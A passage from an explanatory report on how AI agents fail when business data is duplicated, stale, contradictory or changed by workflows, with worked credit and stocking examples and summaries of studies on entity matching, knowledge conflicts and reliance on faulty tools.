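Suppose Northgate's two records are still waiting for a clerk when the company orders $30,000 of sheet metal. The wholesaler's agent is allowed to accept an order if it keeps the customer within its credit limit. The salesperson's record and the web shop's record each went through a credit review, and each review set a limit of $50,000.

| | Customer 2210 | Customer 5873 | Northgate in reality |
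|---|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Owed before the order | $45,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 |
| Owed if the order goes on this record | $75,000 | $40,000 | $85,000 |

The order arrives under number 5873. The agent adds $30,000 to $10,000, gets $40,000 and accepts the order. Northgate, which was already over its limit before it ordered, now owes $85,000, which is $35,000 more than the wholesaler approved.

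Every value the agent read was correct. The balance was up to date and came from the system of record, and both records showed the same limit. Checking the date or source of record 5873 would have found nothing wrong.

Merging the records helps only if the survivorship rules suit each field. A rule that keeps the newest balance might keep the $10,000, and the order would pass as before. Adding the limits as well as the balances would give a limit of $100,000, so $85,000 would pass too. The correct golden record adds the balances but counts the limit once, and creating it requires someone to know that both reviews concerned the same company.

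A wrong merge would cause the opposite mistake. If records 2210 and 5873 belonged to different companies and were merged, the combined record would show a debt of $55,000, and the agent would turn away a customer who owes only $10,000.

### Certain answers from contradictory records

Databases can reject some contradictions through integrity constraints, which are rules that the data must satisfy, such as allowing only one credit limit per customer number. But a constraint inside the finance system does not cover the sales system, so a conflict between the two appears only when someone combines their data. The table shows the combined data.

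| Row | Customer | City | Credit limit | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 | Cleveland | $50,000 | Finance |
| 2 | 301 | Cleveland | $80,000 | Sales |
| 3 | 302 | Toledo | $60,000 | Finance |

In 1999 the computer scientists Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki proposed a way to query such data without first deciding which row is wrong. They define a repair as a version of the database that satisfies the constraints and differs from the original as little as possible. This example has two repairs, one with rows 1 and 3 and the other with rows 2 and 3. Deleting both rows for customer 301 would also remove the conflict, but the result is not a repair, because either row could be restored without bringing the conflict back. A query answer is certain if it holds in every repair.

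| Question | If row 1 stays | If row 2 stays | Certain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which city is customer 301 in? | Cleveland | Cleveland | Cleveland |
| What is customer 301's limit? | $50,000 | $80,000 | None |
| Who has a limit of at least $60,000? | 302 | 301 and 302 | 302 |
| What do all limits add up to? | $110,000 | $140,000 | Between $110,000 and $140,000 |

An agent can still take some actions when records contradict each other. If customer 301 owes $25,000 and orders $20,000 of goods, the new total of $45,000 is within both limits, so the agent can accept the order. A $40,000 order would bring the total to $65,000, which only the sales system's limit allows, so the agent would need to find out which limit is right.

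The number of repairs grows quickly, and twenty customers with two limits each already produce more than a million. Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki avoided listing them by rewriting the question. A search for customers with a row of at least $60,000 becomes a search for customers who have such a row and no row below $60,000. This works for some kinds of question, but for others the computation can become very slow.

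A "certain" answer is certain only relative to the database. If customer 301's limit is really $40,000 and both systems are wrong, the $20,000 order should have failed. Zhang likewise cautions that certain answers never establish a claim about the world. The method also requires someone to have already worked out which records belong to the same customer. Northgate's two records have different customer numbers, so they violate no constraint, and a certain answer would still put customer 5873's debt at $10,000.

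### Choosing between records

Consistent query answering treats all repairs alike, but companies often have reason to prefer one. If finance is the system of record for credit limits, the company can discard row 2, which leaves a limit of $50,000. An agent can make the same choice if it finds out which system is authoritative.

*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on contradictory records in a simulated company that tracks deals in two sales systems, Salesforce and HubSpot. One deal had two conflicting amounts, and the agents had to say which one the company had committed to in its forecast, and for which quarter. A field on the HubSpot record named Salesforce as the system of record. Six models, each running in two agent programs, answered correctly in 7 of 36 attempts. Claude Fable 5.1 was right in all six of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in one of six.

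Some of the failures probably had other causes, because an answer counted only if both the amount and the quarter were right, and the weakest models failed nearly every question, including those without conflicting records. Fable's result shows that a strong model can use such a field. In two other questions, no field identified the right record, and Fable failed every attempt. One of them asked which of several renewal offers a customer had signed, and the clue was that only one offer was still valid on the signing date. All the agents together answered these two questions correctly once in 72 attempts.

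Each renewal offer correctly states what the company offered at the time, and only one became the contract, so the offers do not contradict one another. Many apparent contradictions are like this, including the quarterly and yearly dividends on the stock websites. Two values conflict only if they describe the same thing at the same time, in the same unit and under the same definition. The table gives invented examples in which one of these differs.

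| Values on file | Why both can be right |
|---|---|
| A valve costs €120 and €1,440 | The higher price is for a box of twelve |
| A valve costs €120 and €144 | The higher price includes 20% sales tax |
| A valve costs €120 and €131 | The higher price applies from July |
| A contract is worth $40,000 and $120,000 | One figure is for a year and the other for three years |

Always using the value from the system of record would sometimes be a mistake. For example, if that system is finance's and stores prices with tax, its value is wrong for an agent that needs the price without tax. Differences in format can also look like contradictions. Glock and colleagues mention that Austrians often write the postal code 1220 as A-1220, and a program that compares the characters will report a conflict.

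The definition that would resolve a contradiction is often not in the database. Zhang cites a study in which a short document defining a company's measures raised the accuracy of model-written database queries by 17 to 23 percentage points. The study used only one dataset, but writing down what "revenue" or "open order" means takes little work compared with most other remedies.

### Confused identifiers and wrong joins

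An agent that queries databases has to connect records from different tables, usually by joining rows that share an identifier. Ahmed lists the ways in which this goes wrong:

- In identifier confusion, the agent uses one kind of number where the query needs another. A telephone company may have a billing number, a contract number and a service number for the same customer, and they are not interchangeable.
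- In a wrong join, the agent connects two tables through a column that has a different meaning in each, such as an "account" column that contains customer accounts in one and service identifiers in the other.
- In a silent data subset, the query leaves out some rows, for example because some customers have no entry in the table that translates between numbering systems. The remaining rows look like a complete answer.

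Duplicates make joins harder to get right. Suppose Northgate owes the wholesaler $55,000, and the wholesaler's agent has to calculate that total. If the agent joins invoices to customers by customer number and looks up 5873, it gets $10,000. If it joins them by company name instead, every invoice matches both of Northgate's customer records and is counted twice, so the total comes to $110,000.

Ahmed recommends a registry that translates each customer's main identifier into the number each system uses, so the model does not have to guess. In a test with 21 questions, an agent that checked identity, permissions and joins gave no confidently wrong answers, compared with eight for an agent that ran its queries directly. But both agents took about 0.4 milliseconds per answer, far too little time for a call to a language model. The test therefore compares two program designs and does not measure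 how often models confuse identifiers.

### Language models as record matchers

A language model can also do the matching itself when given two records and asked whether they describe the same thing. Shrestha (2026), in *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?*, tried this with GPT-4o-mini on Abt-Buy, a benchmark made from the catalogs of two electronics retailers, and compared it with a rule that treats two products as a match when the number of words their names share is above a threshold.

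| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap rule | 0.994 | 0.910 | 0.950 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.999 | 0.902 | 0.948 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples and advice on product codes | 0.994 | 0.846 | 0.914 |

Precision is the share of declared matches that are right, recall is the share of true matches that the method finds, and F1 combines the two. The model given no examples did about as well as the rule, but they made different mistakes. The model recognized products whose names the shops had abbreviated differently, while the rule did better when two descriptions shared an exact product code but little else.

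Shrestha then told the model to give more weight to product codes. On a small sample, this corrected 28 of 67 errors and made only one of 50 correct answers wrong, but on the full set it made the model worse. A company that adjusts its prompt after looking at a few dozen pairs could easily make its own results worse in the same way.

The test was easy. Half of its 2,194 pairs were matches, and the rest were random pairs of products, few of which were hard to tell apart. Shrestha cites another test on the same catalogs, with about eight non-matches for every match, in which a model's F1 was only 0.849.

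Matches are far rarer still in a real customer file. The model's precision of 0.999 corresponds to about one false match among 1,097 non-matching pairs. At that rate, comparing all 50 million pairs in the wholesaler's file would produce about 45,000 false matches along with 450 true ones. One error is not enough to estimate a rate, but the calculation shows why a company should not merge records automatically just because a model scored well on balanced pairs. The company would first use blocking to reduce the number of pairs, which would leave the ones that look alike.

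GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models probably do better on difficult pairs of records. Their background knowledge should help them recognize a company that trades under one name and signs contracts under another. But it can't help them determine whether two records for a John Miller in the same town refer to the same person if the records contain only the name and town.

### Agents that find two similar records

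Agents search for a customer and act on what the search returns, and they rarely get a clear pair of records to compare. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, gave five models 60 office tasks such as emailing "Alex" about a product launch. When the models had to act without asking, they chose the right tool every time but the wrong person, document or event in 24 to 26% of runs.

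These averages combine very different error rates. The models chose wrongly in 20% of runs when people shared a name, but never when records only had very similar titles or descriptions. When the request gave no way to identify the target, any action counted as an error, so a model that was not allowed to ask for clarification was bound to fail.

What the search tool returns strongly affects whether agents ask before acting. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do things like cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when there were two reservations under that name. They changed only what the search returned. The table shows how often agents acted without asking. The newer models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

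| Search result | 36 earlier agents | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| One reservation, with no sign of another | 79% | 93 to 100% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

Whenever the search result included a count of reservations, the newer models opened the other reservation and then held back from acting. Without a count, the result was the same as it would be for a single reservation, so nothing in it indicated that there was another to look for.

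Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer, with the same name and ZIP code as an existing one, to a simulated online shop whose search tool returns only the first match. When the wrong customer came first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two newer models did so in about a fifth. A tool that asked for the street address and returned only the matching account prevented these errors. With this tool, the agents completed as many tasks as they did without the second customer.

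Neither test includes true duplicates. The agent should find out which Sophia Silva is meant, but for Northgate it should open both records and add up the debts. Asking which account to use would not help, since Northgate could truthfully name 5873. The street check would be worse. The two records have different streets, so if Northgate gives the address on record 5873, the tool returns only that record and the agent never sees the $45,000 on the other one.

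## How a hidden defect becomes a wrong order

Many defects never cost a company anything. If a supplier's fax number is wrong but nobody sends faxes, the mistake can stay in the database for years without doing harm. A defect causes a loss when an agent reads the record, misses the mistake, acts differently because of it, and leaves the company worse off than the right value would have.

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, calls a record decision-critical if changing or removing it changes what the agent does while everything else stays the same. In the credit case, Northgate's balance of $10,000 was decision-critical, because the agent would have turned the order down if it had seen the full debt of $55,000. A correct record can also be decision-critical, so the study checks for the defect separately. It attributes a failure to a stored record only if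 the record was wrong or did not apply to the task, the right record would have led to a different action, and the outcome was incorrect or unsafe.

Whether the agent can notice a defect depends on what its tools return. A defect is visible if something in the agent's context reveals it, such as a second price that contradicts the first. Otherwise it is hidden, as the €18.40 filter price was.

### A stocking problem

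The cost of acting on a hidden defect is easy to calculate in the newsvendor problem, a standard exercise in inventory theory. A newsvendor orders papers in the morning, before knowing how many customers will come, and cannot sell the leftovers the next day.

Suppose a shop sells an item for 10, and demand on any day is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Unsold items are worth nothing. If the shop orders *q* items, it expects to sell *q* − *q*²/200 of them, because a larger order is more likely to exceed demand. If each item costs *c*, the expected profit is

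10(*q* − *q*²/200) − *cq* = (10 − *c*)*q* − *q*²/20

This is highest at *q* = 10(10 − *c*). The table shows what happens when the true cost is 8 but an old price list still has it at 5.

| Agent | Cost it sees | Order | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the formula | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Follows the formula | 5 | 50 | −25 |
| Always orders 40 | 8 or 5 | 40 | 0 |

The agent with the stale cost does its arithmetic correctly and expects a profit of 125.

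For an agent that follows the formula, the expected loss from a wrong cost is five times the square of the error. An error of 3 reduces expected profit by 45, from 20 to −25, while an error of 1 reduces it by only 5. A few badly wrong costs can therefore matter more than many slightly wrong ones. The loss is the same when the recorded cost is too high. If the cost has dropped from 8 to 5 and the agent still sees 8, it orders 20 items, and the expected profit is 80 instead of 125. The shop still makes money and sells out four days in five, so probably nobody would look for a mistake.

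One day's sales would not reveal the problem either. When the true cost is 8, an order of 50 earns more than an order of 20 on more than half of all days, whenever demand is above 44. The larger order does worse on average because it earns at most 60 more on a busy day and up to 240 less on a slow one.

The agent that always orders 40 breaks even on average whichever cost it sees, so the stale price cannot hurt it. Besanson calls this the incompetence shield. But the shop gives up an expected profit of 20 whenever the price is right. The agent that follows the formula does better on average unless more than four in nine of its prices are this badly out of date. If 5% are, its expected profit is 17.75.

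### The SARC-DQ pilot

Besanson tested language models on a stocking problem of this kind, using a benchmark called GIGO-Bench (for "garbage in, garbage out") and a set of data checks called SARC-DQ. For each episode, Besanson compared the cost of the agent's order at a corrupted price with the cost of its order at the true price, under the same demand. A defect counted as converted if it raised the cost by more than 0.5% of the cost of the best order.

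The pilot used Claude Sonnet 5 and cost $5.13. The table shows its two valid runs. The last column measures how closely the agent's orders followed the price.

| Prompt | Orders scored | Stale prices converted by the agent | Converted by the formula alone | Response to price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 89 of 100 | 0% | 44% | 0.000 |
| With the ordering rule | 100 of 100 | 42% | 43% | 0.992 |

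Both agents used the same model, but only the competent one had the rule for the best order in its prompt, so the pilot compared instructions rather than abilities. The naive agent's orders did not change with the price, so stale prices did not add to its costs. Even with correct prices, though, its orders cost $2,520 more than the best ones.

The formula always acted on the stale price, yet it converted only 43% of the defects, probably because, as in the shop, a wrong order often does no harm on the day. The agent's conversion rate of 42% therefore does not mean that it noticed the other 58%. It never flagged a data problem. Neither the words of doubt in its transcripts nor a second model that read them distinguished stale prices from correct ones better than chance.

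The naive agent's behavior resembles a known bias. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small model LLaMA-8B on repeated rounds of the stocking problem. Like people in earlier experiments, the models ordered too little when margins were high and too much when they were low, which suggests they stayed too close to average demand. These biases persisted even when the models had the formula. Sonnet 5 followed the formula almost perfectly, so this part of the finding seems to be out of date.

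In a third run of the pilot, the model's replies ended before they reached the order, and the analysis program could score only 5 of 100. The program still reported that the results supported the hypothesis. Besanson rejected the run but still published it, and required at least 80 scored orders from then on.

### Whether a better model helps

In the main test, Besanson ran four Claude models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The most expensive costs about 15 times as much as the cheapest. Defects the study classed as hidden led to losses 60% of the time with Haiku and 62% with Fable, a difference well within chance (95% interval −5.5 to +8 percentage points). None of the models flagged a data problem. Besanson concludes that a more capable model is no more skeptical of bad data.

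The design almost guaranteed this result. The models never received the date, source or version of a price, so they could not tell a stale price from a current one. All four also had the ordering rule in their prompts, so they would compute much the same order from the same price.

Besanson makes a similar point in a mathematical appendix. A formula that uses the displayed price, the true price and demand, but no information about the model, predicted the measured conversion rates with an average error of 1.5 percentage points. Besanson presents this as the explanation for the flat result. It is a good explanation, but it also means the test mostly confirmed that four models can apply a rule they were given. The lack of warnings from the models is a little more informative for defects that changed the size of a price, such as a switch of units, because a model might have detected that the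 number was unusual.

The test supports the narrower claim that a company cannot fix missing metadata by buying a better model. It does not show what models do with dates they can see. They may still ignore them, as an agent did in one case from AgentCheck, a test of AI agents.

Peng and colleagues looked for similar behavior in 100 real sessions with coding agents. A model picked out 60 candidate cases in which an agent relied on old information after contrary evidence had appeared, and 40 remained after a check of the cited passages and their order. The cases involved failed tasks, corrections by users or unsafe changes. Because the search was for sessions where something had gone wrong, these numbers do not give a failure rate. The agents in these cases used old information despite having contrary evidence, which Besanson's models lacked.

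Peng and colleagues also built 150 test cases with corrupted stored records, and an ordinary agent got 38.7% of them right. With StateWise, which finds the records a decision depends on and verifies them before the agent acts, the agent got 93.3% right. The agent could therefore usually have obtained the correct facts by running a query or asking the developer.

Besanson's 60% also depends on the test's design. An initial run with the naive prompt found no conversions, so Besanson switched to the prompt with the ordering rule for the main experiments, and disclosed the change. Raising the threshold for counting a loss in the formula cut the predicted conversion rate from 62% to 33%, so many of the counted losses were small. The test also used only one vendor's models, one task and artificially inserted errors, so the rate at which bad prices turn into losses in a real purchasing department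 could be quite different.

### What two kinds of check detected

Besanson compared two ways to catch bad records. A critic examined only the payload, while a gate, a program that ran just before the agent acted, could also read the metadata. The gate's six predicates tested a record's age, source, format and completeness, whether it was the only golden record, and whether it agreed with other sources. The table shows what share of 100 defects of each kind the critic and the gate detected.

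| Defect | Critic | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Stale price | 0% | 100% |
| Changed data structure | 0% | 100% |
| Missing required field | 72% | 100% |
| Superseded golden record | 100% | 100% |
| Contradiction between sources | 100% | 100% |
| Duplicate supplier with different terms | 0% | 0% |
| Unannounced change of unit | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong but plausible value | 0% | 0% |

Before the test, Besanson labeled each kind of defect as visible in the payload or only in the metadata, and predicted that the critic would match the gate on the first group and do much worse on the second. Besanson reports that this prediction failed. The critic missed every change of data structure, although the change was visible in the payload, because it had no check for it. It caught every superseded golden record, which had been labeled a metadata defect, because the payload also contained the current record, which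 contradicted the old one. Besanson concludes that detection depends on what a check receives and what it tests for.

Another test suggests that metadata contributed less to the gate's success than its design implies. Besanson degraded all the metadata and reran the gate on six kinds of defect. Detection of stale prices collapsed, and overall detection dropped from 83% to 67%, equivalent to losing one of the six kinds. The gate's lead over the critic on changed structures and missing fields apparently came from better checks, which the critic could also have had.

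The critic detected none of the duplicate suppliers, although a second table has "yes" for the critic in that row. According to the caption, "yes" means that the critic can observe the defect, not that it detected it. A detection rate of zero also fits a later experiment, in which the critic detected 31% of all defects. The rates above average 34%, and the average would have been about 47% if the critic had caught the duplicates. The second table is still confusing, because it has "no" for changes of data structure, which were also in the payload.

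The gate missed the duplicates because it did not compare records stored under different keys. It would have missed Northgate's two customer records for the same reason. So both kinds of check can miss a defect that is visible in principle.

### What the gate saved

The gate replaced each value it rejected with a known good one from a separate store. Besanson predicted that this would recover at least 80% of the losses from bad data. It recovered −4%, meaning losses were slightly higher with the gate than without it.

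Changes of unit accounted for 83% of the recoverable loss, and the gate had no predicate for them. The shop example shows why such errors can account for most of the loss. Suppose the supplier switches from quoting 8 per kilogram to quoting 0.80 per 100 grams. If the agent reads 0.80 as the price per kilogram, it orders 92 kilograms, and the shop's expected profit is about 259 lower than with the best order, compared with 45 lower for the stale price.

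Leaving out the unit changes raises the recovery to 62%, still short of the target. For stale prices, the average loss fell from 134 to about zero when the gate was on, which Besanson describes as full recovery. But the 95% interval for the loss without the gate runs from −32 to 305, so stale prices may not have caused an average loss in that experiment.

Besanson also predicted that the gate would outperform warning the agent, using the critic, and cleaning the data in advance, but this prediction failed too. None of the methods blocked any correct orders, so the planned comparison of detection against false alarms was impossible, and the cleaning method had an unfair advantage because it used the right answers. The gate detected twice as many defects as the critic alone (62% against 31%), but the average remaining loss was 294 with the gate and 311 with the critic, and the intervals for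 the two losses overlap almost completely. Detecting more defects made little difference to the loss because neither method detected the most expensive one.

An appendix applies the same predicates to a second task, deciding which customers should receive a promotion. Defects led to wrong actions 31% of the time, and the gate recovered the entire loss. However, this was calculated without a language model and included only the kinds of defects that the gate's predicates cover, such as expired campaigns and missing consent.

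The gate is designed never to change the source record, so it can't damage the company's data, but any agent that does not go through the gate still gets the stale price. For this reason, Peng and colleagues object to safeguards that only block actions, and StateWise writes confirmed corrections back to the stored record.

### Records that agents leave behind

An agent that acts on a bad record usually creates new records. When the shop's agent orders 50 items at the stale cost of 5, it writes a purchase order with a price of 5 and today's date. Another agent that looks up the last purchase price will find a fresh record that matches the old price list. The record would pass a rule against prices more than 30 days old, and comparing it with the price list would show no conflict. To discover that both prices come from one source, the second agent would need a link from the purchase order back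 to the price list.

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues introduced the term "data cascades" for data problems whose harmful effects compound over time. They interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and Africa who were building AI for uses such as health care, farming and lending. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% two or more in a project. Some cascades took two to three years to surface.

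Missing metadata caused some data problems. A clean-energy project had power plant data without reliable timestamps, so the team made assumptions. The data turned out not to match the satellite images. In another project, field notes that recorded even the time of a lunch break helped the team trace a problem and save a rare ocean dataset.

The interviews were about data for building AI models, and the percentages come from participants' own accounts, so they do not measure how often agents spread errors. But the mechanism is similar. People who receive data without its history make assumptions about what is missing, and the next user cannot tell those assumptions from facts. This could happen much faster with agents, since one agent can read what another wrote a minute earlier.

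Company software can also change records that the agent never touched. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, tested this in ServiceNow, which companies use to manage equipment, support tickets and user accounts. Their version had more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, which are automatic procedures that run when certain data changes. In one logged example, a single update led to 88 recorded changes in four tables.

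In one of their scenarios, equipment requires a security clearance. User X already has three items, and an agent has to assign X two more, D and E, which both require exactly the clearance X has.

1. The agent assigns D, and the tool reports success.
2. X now has more than three items, so a workflow lowers X's clearance by one level.
3. This triggers a second workflow, which removes every item that requires a higher clearance than X now has, including D.
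4. The agent assigns E, and the tool again reports success, although X is no longer cleared for it.

The agent will report that X has both items. In a real company, the equipment register might also show no holder for a laptop that is still on X's desk. A commit guard rechecks the data just before a change takes effect. It would have allowed the first assignment, because X still had the necessary clearance at that moment, but it could have stopped the second.

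Gupta and colleagues gave four models 50 tasks with traps of this kind. In one condition the agents saw only the tools' responses, and in the other they also saw a log of every change to the database. The table shows how often the agents completed the task without breaking a rule.

| Model | Tool responses only | With the log of changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6% | 16% |
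| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 14% |

When the agents saw only tool responses, they completed 22 to 38% of the tasks if rule violations are ignored, but most of these apparent successes broke a rule. The scores were low partly because experts built the tasks around hidden workflows and told the agents to follow the steps in order. Unlike Besanson, Gupta and colleagues also tested the agents with the missing information visible. This helped every model, but even the best one failed 70% of the tasks. The agents lost track of the many changes in the logs, and none recognized the tasks that were impossible under the rules. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may make better use of a log.

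Agents can also damage correct records while editing them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them change a document and then reverse the change, for instance by splitting an accounting ledger into one file per expense category and then merging the files. A perfect editor would return the original document. After ten such pairs of edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content, mostly through a few severe errors. Giving some of the models tools to edit files and run code did not improve the results. The risk is greatest when an agent rewrites a whole price list, and lower when it changes one database field.

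Errors can accumulate further when an agent reads its own earlier output. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, simulated an agent that answers questions from a store of records and adds each answer to the store, which never deletes anything. False records tended either to fade or to take over. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they took over in all 20 runs.

Many of the simulations started with a store in which 90% of the records were false, which is far worse than most company databases. But in a test with real facts, when every record the models retrieved was false, they copied the falsehood 71% of the time on subjects their training covered poorly and 41% on subjects it covered well. Models don't learn a company's part prices in training, so the higher figure is probably the better guide for companies. Chen and colleagues also tried admitting new records only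 if they agreed with existing ones. This made things worse, because most of the existing records were false and the filter kept out the corrections.

Other agents may read these records too. *MemTX* (2026) describes shared memories in which one agent relies on another's note to issue a refund, make a booking or send an email, none of which the company can take back. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) concludes that no role in the organizations studied was responsible for keeping agent memory accurate and up to date, based on the three of its 16 interviewees who discussed the subject in depth. One practitioner said that agents writing new context on top of old created "a new silo" that nobody had planned for, and recalled a coding agent that behaved strangely until someone cleared its memory.

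## How language models handle sources that disagree

Besanson's agents saw one price and had nothing to compare it with. An agent that searches documents often retrieves several answers that disagree, or a single answer that contradicts what the model learned in training. Both are knowledge conflicts, but the agent's chance of noticing the problem differs between them.

When two sources conflict, the agent has both values in its context and can look for a reason to prefer one. When a source conflicts with the model's training, there may be only one document, and the agent can notice the conflict only if that training covered the subject. For example, a model that learned Germany's standard sales tax is 19% could catch the conflict with an accounting guide from late 2020 that lists 16%, a temporary rate. An old cartridge price could not be caught this way, because the model never learned the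 right one.

What a model learned in training also goes out of date, so neither its memory nor the documents should always take precedence. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that any fixed rule, such as always following the document, will be confidently wrong in some settings. They want systems to use an estimate of how often the documents are right. For example, suppose the model alone is right 90% of the time, the documents are right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. The document is right and the model wrong in 9.5% of cases, and the reverse holds in 4.5%, so when they disagree, the document is about twice as likely as the model to be right. If the documents are right only 80% of the time, the figures are 8% and 18%, and the model is more likely to be right.

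Pham and Tran's own method brought no gain where the model lacked knowledge of the subject. That describes most of a company's private records.

### Why sources disagree

The right response to a conflict between sources depends on its cause. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the search results for a question into five types and proposes a response to each.

| Type | Example | Expected response |
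|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Sources date the Titanic's departure to "April 1912" and "10 April 1912" | Give one clear answer |
| Complementary information | Whether public transportation is faster than driving depends on the city | Combine the answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Sources disagree on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Present both sides neutrally |
| Outdated information | Sources give different numbers of countries that recognize same-sex marriage | Use the newer figure, perhaps mentioning the older one |
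| Misinformation | One source gives the date of a TV season's last episode as its release date | Ignore the wrong source |

Most of these types of disagreement occur in company records. The two filter price lists are an example of outdated information, while the prices of one valve and a box of twelve are complementary. Two managers' sales forecasts may be a real dispute. However, the responses were designed for written answers, and an agent that has to enter one forecast in an order form can't present both sides unless it asks a person.

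Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions with about nine Google results each, and trained annotators labeled the type of conflict among each question's results. The best of five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the type correctly for 65.3% of the questions. When models were asked only to answer the question, 59 to 68% of their responses took the expected form. Telling them the correct type raised that share by 24 percentage points on average, while having them predict the type first raised it by 9.

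Telling a model the type of disagreement helped mainly with real disputes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its thinking mode, responded as expected to 36% of these by default and to 88% when told the type. For outdated and false information together, the figure rose only from 74% to 80%. A common mistake with outdated information was to present several figures as possible answers when one had replaced the others.

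*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the classification on 406 of the questions. On those questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3%. Letting the newer model reason for longer lowered its score to 66.7%. The paper also tested 11 decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. These scored 50 to 67%, and most cost far less to run.

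Removing every publication date made no significant difference for any of these 12 models. Khatri and colleagues infer that the models recognize outdated pages from cues in their content, such as the words "former" and "as of". Price lists rarely contain such words. If models rely on such cues, they may do worse with company records than with web pages, even when the records have dates.

A single wrong source was also hard to identify. When Khatri and colleagues planted a false answer in one search result for each of 96 questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 52% of the cases as misinformation.

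It is also unclear how much a predicted type improves the final answer. One automated judge rated 87.9% of answers as appropriate without a type and 91.6% with a predicted one. A second judge's ratings showed no improvement. Both judges rated answers higher with the correct type, so better classification should still improve answers.

### Company documents with several versions

Companies often need to know what was true earlier, whereas questions about the web are mostly about what is true now. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates 30 projects in which teams share figures, find errors and issue corrections through chats, emails, reports and slides, while the old versions stay in the files. Of its 1,613 questions, 212 concern sources that contradict each other, and another 212 concern a value at a particular time or how it changed.

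GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall score. With 10 retrieved records, it answered 36.3% of the questions about contradictory sources and 32.5% of the questions about time. With 50 records, those figures rose to 55.2% and 56.1%. The low scores were partly due to the search, which found only 41% of the necessary records when it retrieved 10 and 57% when it retrieved 50.

Models also chose the wrong value when the right one was available. In one project, the team moved a deadline from September 1 to September 2. The model correctly gave September 2 as the current deadline, but gave the same date when asked for the deadline before the change. In another project, a revised memo corrected an interview count from 43 to 34 and added a new row with the value 23. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34 when asked for the value in the new row.

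Software can help by tracking versions. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes a system that stores successive versions of documents and the changes between them. The system answered 94.4% of questions correctly, and on software documentation it beat ordinary retrieval by 27 to 54 percentage points. Software manuals usually state their version, but a memo re-uploaded under a new name may not.

Sediqin and Thoppanahalli (2026), in *GVD*, address that case by comparing the rules in each new document with those already stored. On 120 company documents, their system grouped versions of the same document with an F1 of 0.97. Few organizations seem to have a comparable system. According to *CLASH* (2026), organizations rely mainly on manual review to keep their policies consistent, and vendors sell automatic contradiction checks even though there is no established benchmark for them.

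### When a tool contradicts what the model knows

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested what 14 models do when a tool returns a wrong result. The agents searched the web to answer factual questions, asked a second language model to summarize documents, or ran code to do arithmetic. The researchers ran each tool normally, then changed only the part of its result that mattered for the answer.

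The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent used the corrupted content in its final answer, out of the runs in which a tool returned it. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model got right without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | Example of a plausible error | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Former chancellor Olaf Scholz is named as the current one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
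| Summarizing model | A paper that introduced a method based on attention is said to use convolution | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | The result is off by a factor of up to two, sometimes with the sign reversed | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Adopting a search result is often reasonable, because the models answered only 55% of the factual questions correctly without searching. The rate at which they replaced correct answers with false search results is harder to justify, especially for facts that never change. Without searching, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" when given corrupted search results.

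The wrong values in the search test were real ones that had once been correct or were easy to confuse with the right answer. Another model rewrote the search results so that these values fitted the surrounding text. Like a stale record, a once-correct value is the right kind of value, is believable, and may match other documents from when it was true.

Yang and colleagues also tried less plausible substitutes. When the results contained an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the German chancellor, agents adopted it 12.6% of the time, compared with 36.9% for an invented name, such as Teslan Fengrave. Agents therefore avoid many errors when the mismatch is obvious, but this doesn't protect them from stale values.

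In the test, all the relevant search results contained the same wrong value, whereas a company's agent might also find the current one. But the model in the test could check the chancellor's name against its training, which a company's agent could not do with a supplier's price.

Four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) did better but still adopted 49 to 59% of the plausible errors on 90 of the search questions, with override rates of 33 to 40%. The sample was small, and the 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14 to 55%. Newer models may resist more of these errors.

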